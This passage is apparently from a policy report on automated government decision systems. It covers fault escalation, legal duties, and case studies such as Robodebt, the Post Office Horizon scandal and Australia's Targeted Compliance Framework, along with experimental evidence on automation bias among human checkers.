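Sometimes an online portal blocks an application, so there is no decision to complain about. *Requirements for electronic procedures in the recent case law*, Pilving's presentation on judgments of the Estonian Supreme Court, describes a man who tried to renew his weapons permit through the police's online portal. The portal blocked his application because it lacked a psychiatrist's certificate, which he could not get in time because of long waiting lists. The court excused his late application and held that authorities must accept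 incomplete applications and set a deadline for the missing documents. The majority did not find the portal itself unlawful, although a dissenting opinion called for such portals to accept incomplete applications and help people correct them. People who give up after a portal blocks their application may never appear in a log of decisions, so an authority should also count blocked applications.

The Helsinki researchers object to the role this gives the public. They read all the statements submitted while Finland was drafting its general legislation on automated decisions, and found that these dealt mainly with the authorities' needs and hardly at all with the citizen's perspective. Yet the authorities rely on citizens as quality controllers, so people have to protect the system's functioning as well as their own rights, even though they are not expected to understand its technology.

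The reply to this criticism is that authorities need error reports in addition to their own checks. The mother knows on which day her son moved, but that date may not be in any register. Without her report, officials could compare the decision with their data for years and find no contradiction. This is a good reason to make reporting easy, but the criticism still holds if an authority has no checks of its own, because a fault that nobody understands well enough to report will then continue. Section 28 c of the Finnish Information Management Act supports the researchers' view, since it makes the authority responsible for monitoring its decisions whether or not anyone complains.

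### Reaching an official in Finland and Germany

A report can lead to a review of the system only if a person reads it. In Finland, the request for review under section 53 f of the Administrative Procedure Act generally ensures that this happens after the decision. The request can cover every part of the decision, so the mother could use it to make an official consider whether the software had used the right day.

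The official who handles her request has to answer it, but section 53 f does not require him to look for other families. Once he discovers that the rule is wrong, however, the authority must correct and document the error under section 28 c. The two duties are in different acts, and different departments may be responsible for them. The agency therefore has to instruct its reviewers to report any fault they find to the responsible official.

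German law also brings a person in before the decision. Under section 24 of the Administrative Procedure Act, an authority that issues decisions automatically must consider factual statements by the party that matter in the individual case and that the automated procedure would miss. The Fiscal Code gives taxpayers a similar right, which they can use by writing an explanation in a special field of the tax return. An official must then deal with the matter.

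With such a field, the mother could have written that her son had lived with her half the time since 14 March, and an official could have decided her application correctly from the start. Officials can also use these explanations to spot faults in the system early. If 40 parents a year use the field to report a mid-month change, the form and the rules probably don't provide for such changes.

But the mother can mention the date only if she suspects that it matters. And if officials decide each of these applications correctly but don't fix the software, it will still refuse parents who leave the field empty.

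### Felling permits in Estonia

An automated decision can harm people other than its recipient. A forest owner who gets a felling permit is satisfied, but neighbours or environmental groups may hear of it only when the trees come down. The Estonian Environmental Board issues tens of thousands of these permits a year, and its software can grant one within seconds of receiving the application, according to Pilving.

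In May 2021 the Environmental Board permitted felling on 8.5 hectares around Päraküla, a village in western Estonia. Climate Litigation Database's *Päraküla selts MTÜ vs. Environmental Board* lists ten felling notifications, while ERR News' *Estonia's top court* mentions four permits for clear-cutting. The land lay in a core area of the green network, a system of natural and semi-natural habitats meant to preserve ecosystems and offset the effects of settlement and economic activity.

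A local environmental association, Päraküla selts, went to court, arguing that felling threatened the network in a place where 20 endangered bird species lived. It also pointed out that the board had given no reasons for its decisions, so nobody could tell whether the board had considered the effect on biodiversity. Two lower courts dismissed the claims.

On 28 September 2023, in case 3-21-979, the Supreme Court of Estonia ruled that the felling permits were unlawful. *Riigikohtu praktika ülevaade* (2023), the court's overview of its recent judgments, explains that the board should have checked whether the green network would remain intact, connected and able to function, taking other effects into account as well. The board must do this before it allows felling in the network.

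The software could not assess this because nobody had programmed it to consider the requirements of the green network. There was also no ready-made rule to program, because the municipality had set no specific conditions for protecting the area. This left the board with broad discretion to weigh the felling against the protection of nature. Software that handles one application at a time could go wrong here, because each felling may look harmless even when several together cut a habitat in two.

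The court held that an authority is responsible for the lawfulness of its system's decisions. The authority must ensure that the data are accurate, complete and up to date, and that the system complies with all legal requirements. If the available technology cannot achieve this, a person has to take part in the decision, ERR News reported. In Pilving's summary, software may make standard discretionary decisions, but an official must decide complex or atypical cases. Estonian authorities are therefore freer to automate than German ones, which section 35a prohibits from fully automating discretionary decisions.

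The judgment is compatible with earlier ones in which Estonian courts upheld automated permits. The Supreme Court said that its ruling was no reason to suspend all permits in the green network, because protecting the network does not require a complete ban on felling. It also rejected the association's argument that the board should have assessed the effect of each felling on the climate.

The lawsuit was one report with a confirmed system cause by the standard proposed above. The same gap could affect any application in the green network for which the local plan set no adequate conditions. But confirming the cause took more than two years, and the board issued tens of thousands of other permits in the meantime. A look-back review could identify permits with the same fault, but it could not restore forests that owners had already felled. Where a wrong decision does irreversible damage, the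 system needs to send doubtful cases to an official before a decision is made.

Few people are in a position to make such a report. Vaarmari and Palts (2024) explain in *Raielubade andmise vaidlused kohtupraktikas 2024. aastal*, their review of Estonian case law, that environmental associations may challenge felling permits on environmental grounds, but individuals may not sue to protect the public interest. In December 2022, the Supreme Court of Estonia accepted that even these associations could not know about every permit as soon as it appeared in the forest register. Estonia issues hundreds of permits a day, and the register had no convenient way to find the ones in or near protected areas.

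The Päraküla judgment has changed how courts treat other permits. In February 2024 an appeal court in Tallinn relied mainly on it to rule felling permits in another part of the green network unlawful. The Environmental Board and the Ministry of Climate thought that a new ten-day wait between the permit and the felling would satisfy the duty to involve the public. In June 2024 the Supreme Court disagreed, because the law requires the authority to hear people before it decides. The court added that an authority cannot use the cost of writing reasons to justify not giving them.

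Vaarmari and Palts wrote their review for the environmental group that brought the February case, but they also report defeats, such as a November 2024 ruling that allowed small sanitary fellings in the green network.

### Tribunal rulings on Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that an authority can receive many well-founded reports and still not review its system. The software averaged a person's yearly income from tax data over fortnights to decide whether she had been overpaid welfare. Michigan made much the same mistake with quarterly wages.

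People could dispute a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed individual decisions by federal authorities. From 2016, the tribunal made a series of decisions that questioned the legal basis for averaging, according to *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a statement to parliament by Shorten, a minister in a later government. Terry Carney, who worked at the tribunal for almost 40 years, repeatedly ruled that the debts were not legally enforceable. In his view, averaged income was too weak as evidence, and welfare recipients did not have to disprove a debt by producing payslips.

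The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023) reports Carney's observation that the department usually appealed quickly when a ruling threatened an important policy. It never appealed a ruling that a robodebt was unlawful. Each of these rulings settled one person's debt, although its reasoning applied to everyone whose debt was based on averaging.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, examined the scheme and reported in 2023. It found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions", as quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The government also did not appeal to the tribunal's second tier, where the cases would have become public, so outsiders could not see how many tribunal decisions had gone against averaging.

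The manager of the appeals branch told the commission that she had not read the key 2017 ruling, in which the tribunal found the calculation inaccurate and unreliable. She explained that the tribunal made 13,000 decisions a year and that a branch of 400 people could not read them all, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). That is about 33 decisions per employee a year, though most of the staff presumably had other work. A list of the cases the department had lost, sorted by ground, would have shown the repeated objection to averaging without anyone having to read every decision.

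But better lists would probably not have been enough. Shorten told parliament that the first legal advice had already found that the scheme conflicted with the legislation. The commission described dishonesty and collusion to keep this hidden, in a passage reproduced on Self-Employed Australia's website. It also found that neither the tribunal nor the Commonwealth Ombudsman had hindered the scheme.

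Requiring a review after a confirmed report helps when an authority does not know about a fault. An authority that knows about the fault and prefers to carry on needs a stricter rule. If it loses a case on a ground that applies to other cases, it should have to either appeal within the deadline or apply the ruling to all comparable cases. An authority that believes the tribunal is wrong can use the appeal to say so in public and let a higher body decide.

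The government ended Robodebt in 2020, after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet) puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. It dates the scheme from 2015, while the EDPS dates it from 2016.

The Royal Commission recommended a system for identifying tribunal decisions that raise significant legal or policy issues and bringing them to the department's attention. It also recommended that the tribunal have a system for publishing its social security decisions. The Australian Government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, some only in principle. In March 2026, Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, was still calling for a law to govern how the public service uses automated decisions, with mandatory requirements for transparency, safeguards and oversight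 (*NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, 2026).

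## What must be passed on to decision-makers when the system malfunctions?

Anyone who learns that an automated system may be making wrong decisions should tell the responsible official the same day, in enough detail for her to decide whether to divert or stop the affected cases. Escalation means passing knowledge of a malfunction to someone with the authority to act on it. A malfunction is any fault in the software, the data or the rules that makes decisions wrong or could do so. In the Robodebt case, the department received warnings but carried on. Other faults are never reported to the department because the people who first see them do not realise that they affect anybody's benefit.

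### Outages and silent faults

Suppose the software at the benefits agency crashes. The online portal shows an error page, applications pile up, and within an hour the IT department, the call centre and the head of the agency all know. Families have to wait, but nobody receives a wrong decision.

Suppose instead that the software keeps running, but an update that Monday adds a filter to delete duplicate records of the same child. The filter treats records as duplicates if the parents, address and date of birth match. Twins match on all three, so the agency starts paying their parents for one child instead of two. The system produces no error message, and every letter looks normal.

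On Tuesday a programmer notices that the filter is deleting more records than she expected. She adds an entry to the IT department's task list: "Duplicate filter too strict, drops valid records." Her colleagues understand the entry and give it low priority because the system is still running. Nobody outside the department could tell from the entry that families are short of money.

Ranking faults by how much they disrupt the service works well for the crash, but it puts the twins' case near the bottom. The ticket form should therefore also ask whether the fault could change the content of a decision. If the programmer answers "yes" or "don't know", the responsible official gets a copy of the ticket. Section 28 c of the Finnish Information Management Act uses the same test for the duty to correct errors.

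### Who needs to know

The programmer, or the supplier if the agency has bought its software, reports to the responsible official and doesn't need proof to do so. The official can ask a lawyer the same day whether, for example, twins count as two children, but only if she knows about the filter that makes the question relevant.

She then has to tell the caseworkers, who still rely on the system's output. If a father of twins phones on Wednesday, a caseworker who does not know about the fault will probably see one child on the screen and conclude that the father filled in the form wrongly. Caseworkers need a short instruction explaining which results to distrust and what to do when such a parent calls. Other authorities may need the same warning, for example a municipality that uses the benefit records to calculate childcare fees.

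The head of the agency needs to know how many decisions are going wrong each day and what it would cost to stop them.

Parents need a letter before the agency has corrected their cases. It should explain that the amount may be too low, that the agency will recalculate it without their having to apply, and whether they should still appeal to protect their rights. If the time limit for an appeal is 30 days, parents who hear of the fault after five weeks may have lost that right.

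If a parent has already appealed, the agency's lawyers must tell the court about the fault before the court relies on the system's records. A prosecutor who uses those records as evidence must do the same. The agency must also report the fault to regulators where a law requires it.

The responsible official should ask each recipient of an emailed instruction to confirm what they have changed, because sending the email does not complete any of these steps. If nobody reads it, the caseworker still sees the same wrong information on screen.

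### What a usable report contains

A useful report answers five questions. For the twins, the answers on Tuesday afternoon might look like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What goes wrong? | Parents of twins receive benefit for one child instead of two |
| Since when? | Since the update on Monday at 6 a.m. |
| Which decisions does it affect? | Grants for children with the same parents, address and date of birth; probably about 11 a day |
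| How certain is this? | An invented application in the test copy confirmed it. Nobody has checked yet whether the fault also affects benefits already in payment |
| What can the agency do now? | Restore Friday's version of the software, or send these applications to an official |

The starting date should be the date of the faulty update, not the day somebody noticed the problem. If the update was made on Monday and the programmer writes "Tuesday", the look-back review will miss the families whose cases were decided on Monday. She should also describe the affected decisions by features recorded in the log, so that a colleague can search for them.

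The easiest answer to leave out is how certain the programmer is about the fault. Without it, decision-makers may treat a confirmed fault as a rumour or shut down the whole system over a guess. The programmer should send the report even if some answers are still "unknown", and fill them in later.

### What a month's delay costs

The agency makes about 548 decisions a day, and 2% of them are on applications for twins. The fault therefore adds about 11 wrong decisions a day, which is about 77 a week or 330 in 30 days.

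Thirty days can pass without anyone being especially slow. Suppose the supplier takes ten days to tell the agency's IT department about the filter, and 110 wrong decisions are made in that time. The department takes another five days to realise that the filter affects payments. The lawyers then take ten days to confirm the statute's rule on twins, and the head decides at the next management meeting, five days later.

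At the Danish rate of 30 minutes to three hours per case, correcting 330 decisions takes 165 to 990 hours. If the agency had acted at the end of the second day, it would have had to correct 22 decisions, which would have taken 11 to 66 hours.

### Warn, divert, suspend or correct

The agency can keep the system running and warn the people who use its output. This may be enough if an official reads the output before deciding, since she can check details such as the number of children on a form herself. But when decisions go out automatically, a warning to staff does not prevent wrong decisions, because no official sees the case in time. The responsible official can issue the warning on her own authority, and should do so even if she also takes a stronger measure.

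The responsible official can also send the affected applications to caseworkers. If each application for twins takes half an hour, 11 a day take five and a half hours, which one employee can manage. If nobody is free, the agency can hold these applications for a few days, so that the parents get the right amount, though late. As argued above, she should be able to divert cases on suspicion alone.

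Suspending the whole system makes sense if nobody can tell which cases the fault affects, or if it affects most of them. A suspension holds up all 548 decisions a day, so the head or a deputy should decide whether to order one.

After a faulty update, the quickest remedy is often to restore the previous version. The responsible official can order this, but somebody first has to check that the old version still matches the current law.

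None of these measures helps the families who have already received a wrong decision. Only someone with the legal power to reopen those decisions can correct them. That power usually belongs to the officials who decide such cases, or to an appeal body or court once a case is pending there. The head has to provide the staff to correct the decisions.

### What the law requires in Finland and the EU

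The explicit duty to notify others in the Finnish Information Management Act concerns outages. Under section 13 a, as Finlex published it in 2023, an authority must promptly inform those who use its data if a disruption prevents or threatens to prevent access to the data. If the population register breaks down, for example, the authority responsible for it must tell the benefits agency. The authority must also estimate how long the disruption will last, suggest other ways of using the data where possible, and announce when the disruption is over. It also has to assess the risks to its operations and prepare for disruptions.

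Section 13 a does not apply if the register stays available but sends wrong dates of birth. When such an error could affect a decision, section 28 c requires the agency to correct and document it without delay, but does not specify whom the agency must tell. The agency can hardly correct a decision without informing the party, but parents whose cases it has not yet reached have no express right under that section to a warning. The act therefore has more detailed notification rules for outages, which people notice without being told, than for incorrect data.

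The EU's AI Act goes further for high-risk AI systems, although its duties for the uses listed in Annex III do not apply until 2 December 2027. Article 26(5) applies when an authority has reason to consider that a system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed. The authority must then, without undue delay, suspend use of the system and inform both the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for such products). If the authority identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the regulator.

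The provider has to report as well. Under the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 73*, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the regulator. The act counts a malfunction as a serious incident if it directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious harm to property or the environment
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
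- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights

For benefits, the last of these is the most relevant. Suppose a machine-learning model helps officials assess applications and, after retraining, wrongly rates applicants from one ethnic group as less credible. This could breach EU rules against discrimination, which would make it a serious incident. The twins fault would not be a serious incident, because the software follows written rules and is not AI under the act.

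Providers must generally report an incident within 15 days of learning of it, according to the law firm Jones Walker (2025). The limit is ten days if someone dies, and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. In September 2025 the European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template, and consulted on them until 7 November.

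Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website. But the EU has postponed the duties for Annex III, so a provider of software for assessing benefit claims will probably have nothing to report under Article 73 before December 2027.

Neither article requires anyone to tell the people who received the decisions. The reporting deadline alone would not limit the damage, because a system that makes 11 wrong decisions a day will have made about 165 by the time a provider reports on the fifteenth day. The authority's duty to suspend the system is therefore more important than the deadline.

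### Horizon at the UK Post Office

The Post Office, a state-owned company, used an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. Although Horizon did not issue administrative decisions, the Post Office relied on its figures to demand money from subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches. The figures were also used to prosecute subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting, and the Post Office brought many of these prosecutions itself.

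Before the Post Office introduced Horizon, some employees of Fujitsu, its supplier, had discovered that the system could show false losses or gains in a branch's accounts, according to the first volume of the final report by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025). This version, now known as Legacy Horizon, remained in use until 2010. In the *Introduction* to that volume, the inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, finds that a number of employees at both Fujitsu and the Post Office knew that its successor, Horizon Online, also produced false gains and losses.

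The knowledge therefore did reach the customer. Covering the inquiry's findings for The Independent, Payne (2025) reports that a number of senior people at the Post Office knew that Legacy Horizon could make errors. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" when prosecuting subpostmasters.

In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal described how the Post Office had consistently asserted in criminal cases that Horizon was reliable, and had failed to disclose material that could have helped defendants challenge this. In July 2013 a barrister acting for the Post Office advised that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence in prosecutions had known of faults and not mentioned them. The Post Office then set up regular calls to collect reports of problems with Horizon. In August the same barrister wrote that someone had given an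 instruction to shred the minutes of one call. The court quashed 39 convictions. The High Court had already found, in a 2019 civil case, that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls.

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. A subpostmaster accused of taking money that had never existed therefore needed the supplier's fault records, which she could get only if the Post Office disclosed them.

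In its closing statement to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024), the Post Office described a mindset in which Horizon had no bugs and any problems were due to user error or dishonesty. It added that its senior staff had little experience of IT in the early years. The Post Office was under heavy criticism, and ignorance was a less damaging explanation than concealment. The inquiry's findings about senior staff suggest that ignorance does not fully explain what happened. But the mindset helps explain why reports from the branches failed to expose the fault, because people who assume the software is right will suspect a subpostmaster who reports an unexplained shortfall.

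The inquiry found that 59 victims had contemplated suicide and that ten of them had attempted it, Payne reports.

In mid-2026, Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* reported that the rest of the inquiry's report would appear in September 2026 at the earliest, and that the police were waiting for it before recommending any charges.

An authority that uses a system's records against somebody should have to ask the supplier for all known faults that could have affected those records, and pass the answer to the prosecutor, the court and the defence. It should ask the support staff who keep the list of faults, because a sales manager may not know that any have been recorded.

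### Software errors in Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework

Since July 2018 the Targeted Compliance Framework has determined when Australian jobseekers lose income support for missing appointments, job searches and other obligations. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy, and Services Australia, a separate agency, handles the payments. Jobseekers receive demerits for failures without a valid reason. After five demerits and an assessment, they can enter a "penalty zone", where the first failure costs them one week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. The third cancels their payment, and they have to wait four weeks and apply again.

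The department's IT staff discovered in April 2020 that the software kept some people in the penalty zone for too long, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). In June 2021 the department found a second error with the same effect. It realised only in July 2023 that these errors had led to wrong penalties, and repaired the software in August and September. The two errors affected 1,165 people.

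DEWR's *Secretary's opening statement to Senate Education and Employment References Committee* (2025) attributes the delay to the department having "incorrectly characterised" the issue in 2020, because it had paused jobseekers' obligations during the pandemic. The error may well have looked harmless then, since nobody was incurring penalties. It was bound to do harm once the obligations returned, but nobody made sure that the department looked at it again.

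The repair introduced another error, which left people in the penalty zone after the department had removed one of their demerits. This error led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people before the department fixed it in April 2024. A month later, staff comparing the business rules with the software found a fault that had existed since 2018 and had affected 88 people. By February 2025 the department had repaid A$1.23 million to about 1,280 of the 1,326 people affected by these errors.

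### A change in the law that never reached the software

The most serious failure in the framework came from a change in the law that the software did not reflect, rather than from a programming error. Until 8 April 2022, the law stated that the authority "must" reduce or cancel a payment if a jobseeker in the penalty zone had no reasonable excuse for a further failure. An amendment then replaced "must" with "may", so officials had to consider whether the penalty was appropriate, for instance if someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day. The software still cancelled the payment as soon as an official at Services Australia recorded that there was no reasonable excuse.

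Services Australia had nearly discovered the problem a year earlier. In April 2021 its staff read a draft of the bill, asked what the removal of "must" would mean, and said it was "critically important" to meet. After the meeting, DEWR wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes, not change them. The Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again.

At DEWR, the policy team assumed that the lawyers knew how the automation worked, the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the amendment meant, and neither asked the other. The Ombudsman also doubted that the quality checks could have found the error. The department tested the software against its business rules, which nobody had updated. Services Australia looked for decisions without a basis in legislation, but it believed that the erroneous decisions had one.

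The question came up again by chance, when external lawyers were advising DEWR on another matter. The Ombudsman's two reports and the Secretary's statement show how long the news then took to travel:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | External lawyers tell DEWR that the cancellations may be unlawful |
| March 2024 | DEWR receives draft legal advice |
| 4 July 2024 | The Secretary, who heads DEWR, pauses the cancellations without a public announcement |
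| 27 November 2024 | DEWR staff inform the Ombudsman's office |
| 26 February 2025 | The Secretary tells a parliamentary committee |
| 5 June 2025 | DEWR starts writing to the people affected |

Between April 2022 and July 2024, 964 people lost their payments through 985 such decisions. If the decisions were spread evenly, there were about 37 a month. Roughly 350 would then have come after the lawyers' first warning, and between 110 and 150 after the draft advice.

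The Ombudsman and the department disagree about when the Secretary should have acted. The Ombudsman left open whether she should have paused the cancellations in September 2023, but thought the draft advice had given DEWR enough certainty and that, by continuing, the department had passed the risk to jobseekers. The Secretary replied in a letter released with DEWR's *Commonwealth Ombudsman Investigation into the Targeted Compliance Framework Draft report 1* (2025). She regretted that the delay had affected more people, but said the department had treated the question as urgent and taken it to the most senior levels of the public service. In her view, she had no advice based on all the relevant facts until July 2024, partly because the system was so convoluted that the lawyers had trouble tracing how it made decisions.

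She also had a legal argument for not suspending the entire framework. An official cannot stop applying a statute just because somebody has raised a doubt. InnovationAus' *Govt's employment tech raises legal doubts* quotes her as saying in 2025 that, unless she formed the view that part of the framework was unlawful, she was "actually obliged to continue to administer the system".

But this argument is weaker for the cancellations themselves. After the amendment, the law no longer required anyone to cancel a payment, so the department could have held back these cases, only about 37 a month, while it waited for advice without disobeying parliament. A serious doubt was enough reason to wait, because a wrongly delayed penalty would have cost the state four weeks of one person's income support, whereas a wrong cancellation could leave somebody unable to pay the rent.

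### After the decision to stop

When the Secretary decided to pause cancellations, not everyone who needed to know learned of it immediately. After the decision, the software still cancelled the payments of another 45 people under a different provision, which applies when someone fails to re-engage with employment services within four weeks.

*Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report on the case, describes a letter of 7 February 2025. It warned a jobseeker that the next failure might lead to cancellation, although such cancellations had stopped seven months earlier. The guidelines for the private employment services that record demerits apparently did not mention the pause until June 2025. A decision to suspend part of a system should therefore come with a list of every letter, guideline and web page that describes that part.

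The delay also made it harder to correct past decisions. DEWR reviewed each of the 964 cases itself and recommended compensation where it concluded that an official applying the law correctly would not have cancelled the payment. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 people, about A$936,000 in total. Others could send more information, but some had lost their payments more than three years earlier. The Ombudsman considered it unfair to expect people to find old evidence when the agencies had made the error. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with 16% of the people using the employment service.

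In August 2026, the department's new Secretary, Duggan, wrote in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that each paused provision would resume only once he was satisfied that the decisions and the software complied with the law. According to DEWR, cancellations for failing to re-engage and suspensions for refusing work resumed on 26 October 2026. The department expects the remaining provisions, including the cancellations that started the affair, to resume in early 2027, with people involved in key parts of the decisions. It also planned to start inviting people to claim compensation in October 2026, using its own data to identify those most likely to be eligible.

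### Why reports stall

Reports often stall when nobody is clearly responsible for the issue. At DEWR the policy team, the lawyers and the IT staff each knew part of the answer, and the Secretary described the department's governance as fragmented. The obvious remedy is to make one person responsible for asking, whenever a law changes, what the software will do differently. Finland has required authorities to name someone responsible for quality assurance since 2023, but the requirement alone doesn't show that reports are now passed on faster. DEWR and Services Australia have introduced a protocol that sets out who does what when they prepare legislation. Duggan's update describes it but gives no results.

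A contract that penalises a supplier for each fault can give it a reason to conceal faults, describe them as minor or blame the user. The contract could waive the penalty for any fault that the supplier reports within a day, and double it for any fault that the supplier knew about and concealed. It should also let the supplier's technicians contact the responsible official without going through the account manager. These clauses seem sensible, but neither Horizon nor the Australian case provides a test of them.

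Employees have similar reasons to fear blame, and those who hear of an instruction to shred minutes will infer that the organisation does not welcome written reports. Civil aviation protects people who promptly report safety problems, unless they acted wilfully or with gross disregard for an obvious risk. This remedy has been tested in practice more than the others discussed here, but mostly in fields where accidents are visible. The lessons may not fully apply to an office where a wrong payment can go unnoticed for years.

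The easiest problem to prevent is probably IT staff closing a ticket as a technical matter. If a fault could affect the content of a decision, only the responsible official should be able to close the ticket. When a fault is harmless only because part of the system is paused, the ticket should stay open, and nobody should be able to restart that part until someone has dealt with the fault. This rule would have brought the Australian error of April 2020 back to the department's attention before the penalties resumed.

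The Ombudsman recommends better assurance and faster correction in general terms but reports no trial of a rule like this. In addition to holding escalation drills, an authority can test the rule on its own records with little effort. A lawyer and a programmer could review 100 tickets that the IT department closed last year and ask whether each fault could have changed a decision. If any such fault was not passed on to decision-makers, the people it affected may still be waiting for a correction.

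## Do human checkers notice the errors?

Human checkers miss many errors, and they tend to miss more when they see the machine's answer before they have formed their own. This matters because sampling and complaint handling both rely on an official to recognise a wrong decision. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people receive a computer's recommendation and then decide for themselves. Researchers often include some wrong recommendations on purpose to see whether people correct them.

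### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias can lead people to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it (an error of omission) or to act on the machine's wrong advice (an error of commission). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, describes both kinds of error in older studies of aviation and of people monitoring automated tasks. It also cites newer evidence of automation bias in decisions made with AI, including medical diagnoses.

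The custody fault at the invented benefits agency could lead to errors of omission or commission. A supervisor who reads a list of system warnings each morning will find nothing about custody and may conclude that the system is working (omission). When the mother whose son moved on 14 March asks for a review, an official may read on the screen that the boy did not live with her and confirm the refusal (commission).

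People also reject good advice from software, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. A caseworker who remembers that the software once underpaid parents of twins may keep overriding it after the fault is fixed, and so introduce errors of her own.

Following the software is often sensible. Suppose it decides 95% of cases correctly and an official working alone decides 90% correctly. In 1,000 cases, an official who always follows the software makes 50 mistakes, and one who always ignores it makes 100. To do better than the software, an official has to recognise some of its 50 errors and overturn fewer correct decisions than wrong ones.

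In 2010 the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies of automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military. They concluded that people who skip checking an aid's output are directing their limited attention elsewhere. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises their review as finding that people are especially likely to skip the check when they have a lot to think about.

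In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who labelled data with the help of AI, participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Those who thought well of AI also corrected fewer. Officials face similar extra work when they can confirm a refusal with one click but have to fill in a form to change it.

### Benefits caseworkers with a chatbot

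Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. These caseworkers help people apply for food assistance but do not decide the applications. Each answered 45 deliberately difficult multiple-choice questions about the eligibility rules, based on errors that quality controllers find in real cases. One question asked whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment.

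A control group of 31 caseworkers answered without help. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion next to each question. The researchers had prepared the suggestions and set how many were correct, from 53% for the worst chatbot to 100% for the best. The results therefore don't depend on how good chatbots were in 2025.

On average the suggestions helped. The control group got 49% of the answers right, and the caseworkers with a chatbot got 70%. But a wrong suggestion did a lot of damage, as a comparison of the 35 questions for which the researchers had prepared wrong suggestions shows:

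| Questions | Correct answers after a wrong suggestion | Correct answers without a suggestion | Correct answers after a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 29.7% | 75% | 85.4% |
| Medium | 22.2% | 53.9% | 79.1% |
| Hard | 13.2% | 22.4% | 67.7% |
| All 35 | 18.5% | 38% | 72.9% |

Three out of four caseworkers answered easy questions correctly without advice, but fewer than one in three did after a wrong suggestion. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the exact figures are uncertain, but wrong suggestions reduced accuracy at every level of difficulty.

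From the table one can work out how reliable a chatbot must be before it helps. If a share q of its suggestions is right, caseworkers will answer this percentage of easy questions correctly:

85.4 × q + 29.7 × (1 − q)

On easy questions, caseworkers using the chatbot match the 75% they achieve alone when it is right about 81% of the time, and a less accurate chatbot makes them worse. On hard questions, it needs to be right only about 17% of the time to be useful. The calculation assumes that the chatbot's accuracy doesn't affect how people respond to its suggestions, which seems fair because Gosciak and colleagues found no significant difference in how often caseworkers agreed with good and bad chatbots. An authority should be most careful about showing officials a proposed result in cases they already know how to decide.

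The same caseworkers also underused good advice. Even when every suggestion was right, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. They seem to have followed the chatbot at a fairly constant rate, about 70% of the time by their own account, without being able to tell when it was wrong.

The caseworkers also did not spend more time on questions when they were given a suggestion. The median was about 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without. Since that time included reading the suggestion, they can hardly have checked it as an additional step.

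The researchers asked participants not to use outside help, whereas a real caseworker can look up the rules. More than a third of the participants also failed a test of whether they were reading the instructions closely. The researchers kept these participants in the main analysis, arguing that real caseworkers' attention is divided at work too.

### Teachers, recruiters and bankers

A wrong result can be harder to correct simply because people believe it comes from AI. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong score. Some teachers read that a person had given the score, and others that AI had. According to Silicon Canals, 1,339 working teachers in Greece took part. In one example, the work deserved eight points but the proposed score was five, and the teachers had all the information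 they needed on the screen to notice the error.

When the score was too harsh, the teachers' revised marks were on average 22% further from the correct mark if they thought the score came from AI rather than a person. The effect is moderate, but it occurred among professionals doing a familiar task, and a score that is too harsh resembles a wrongful refusal of a benefit.

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, examined whether human overseers prevent discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend money to. The researchers paid the professionals according to how one of their chosen applicants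 had performed in an earlier task.

One group of 460 decided alone. Another 474 received recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 received them from a "generic" model that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told this last group that the model used gender and nationality and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

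The professionals followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. This preference disappeared when they used the fair model, and they favoured men when they used the discriminatory one. Bias by nationality remained even with the fair model.

Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, because participants often ignored the advice. Even when the model rated one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the model's advice. But the discriminatory model still changed the outcome. An overseer can reject much of a system's advice and still make decisions that are, overall, biased in the same direction as the system's, and nobody can detect this bias from a single pair of applicants.

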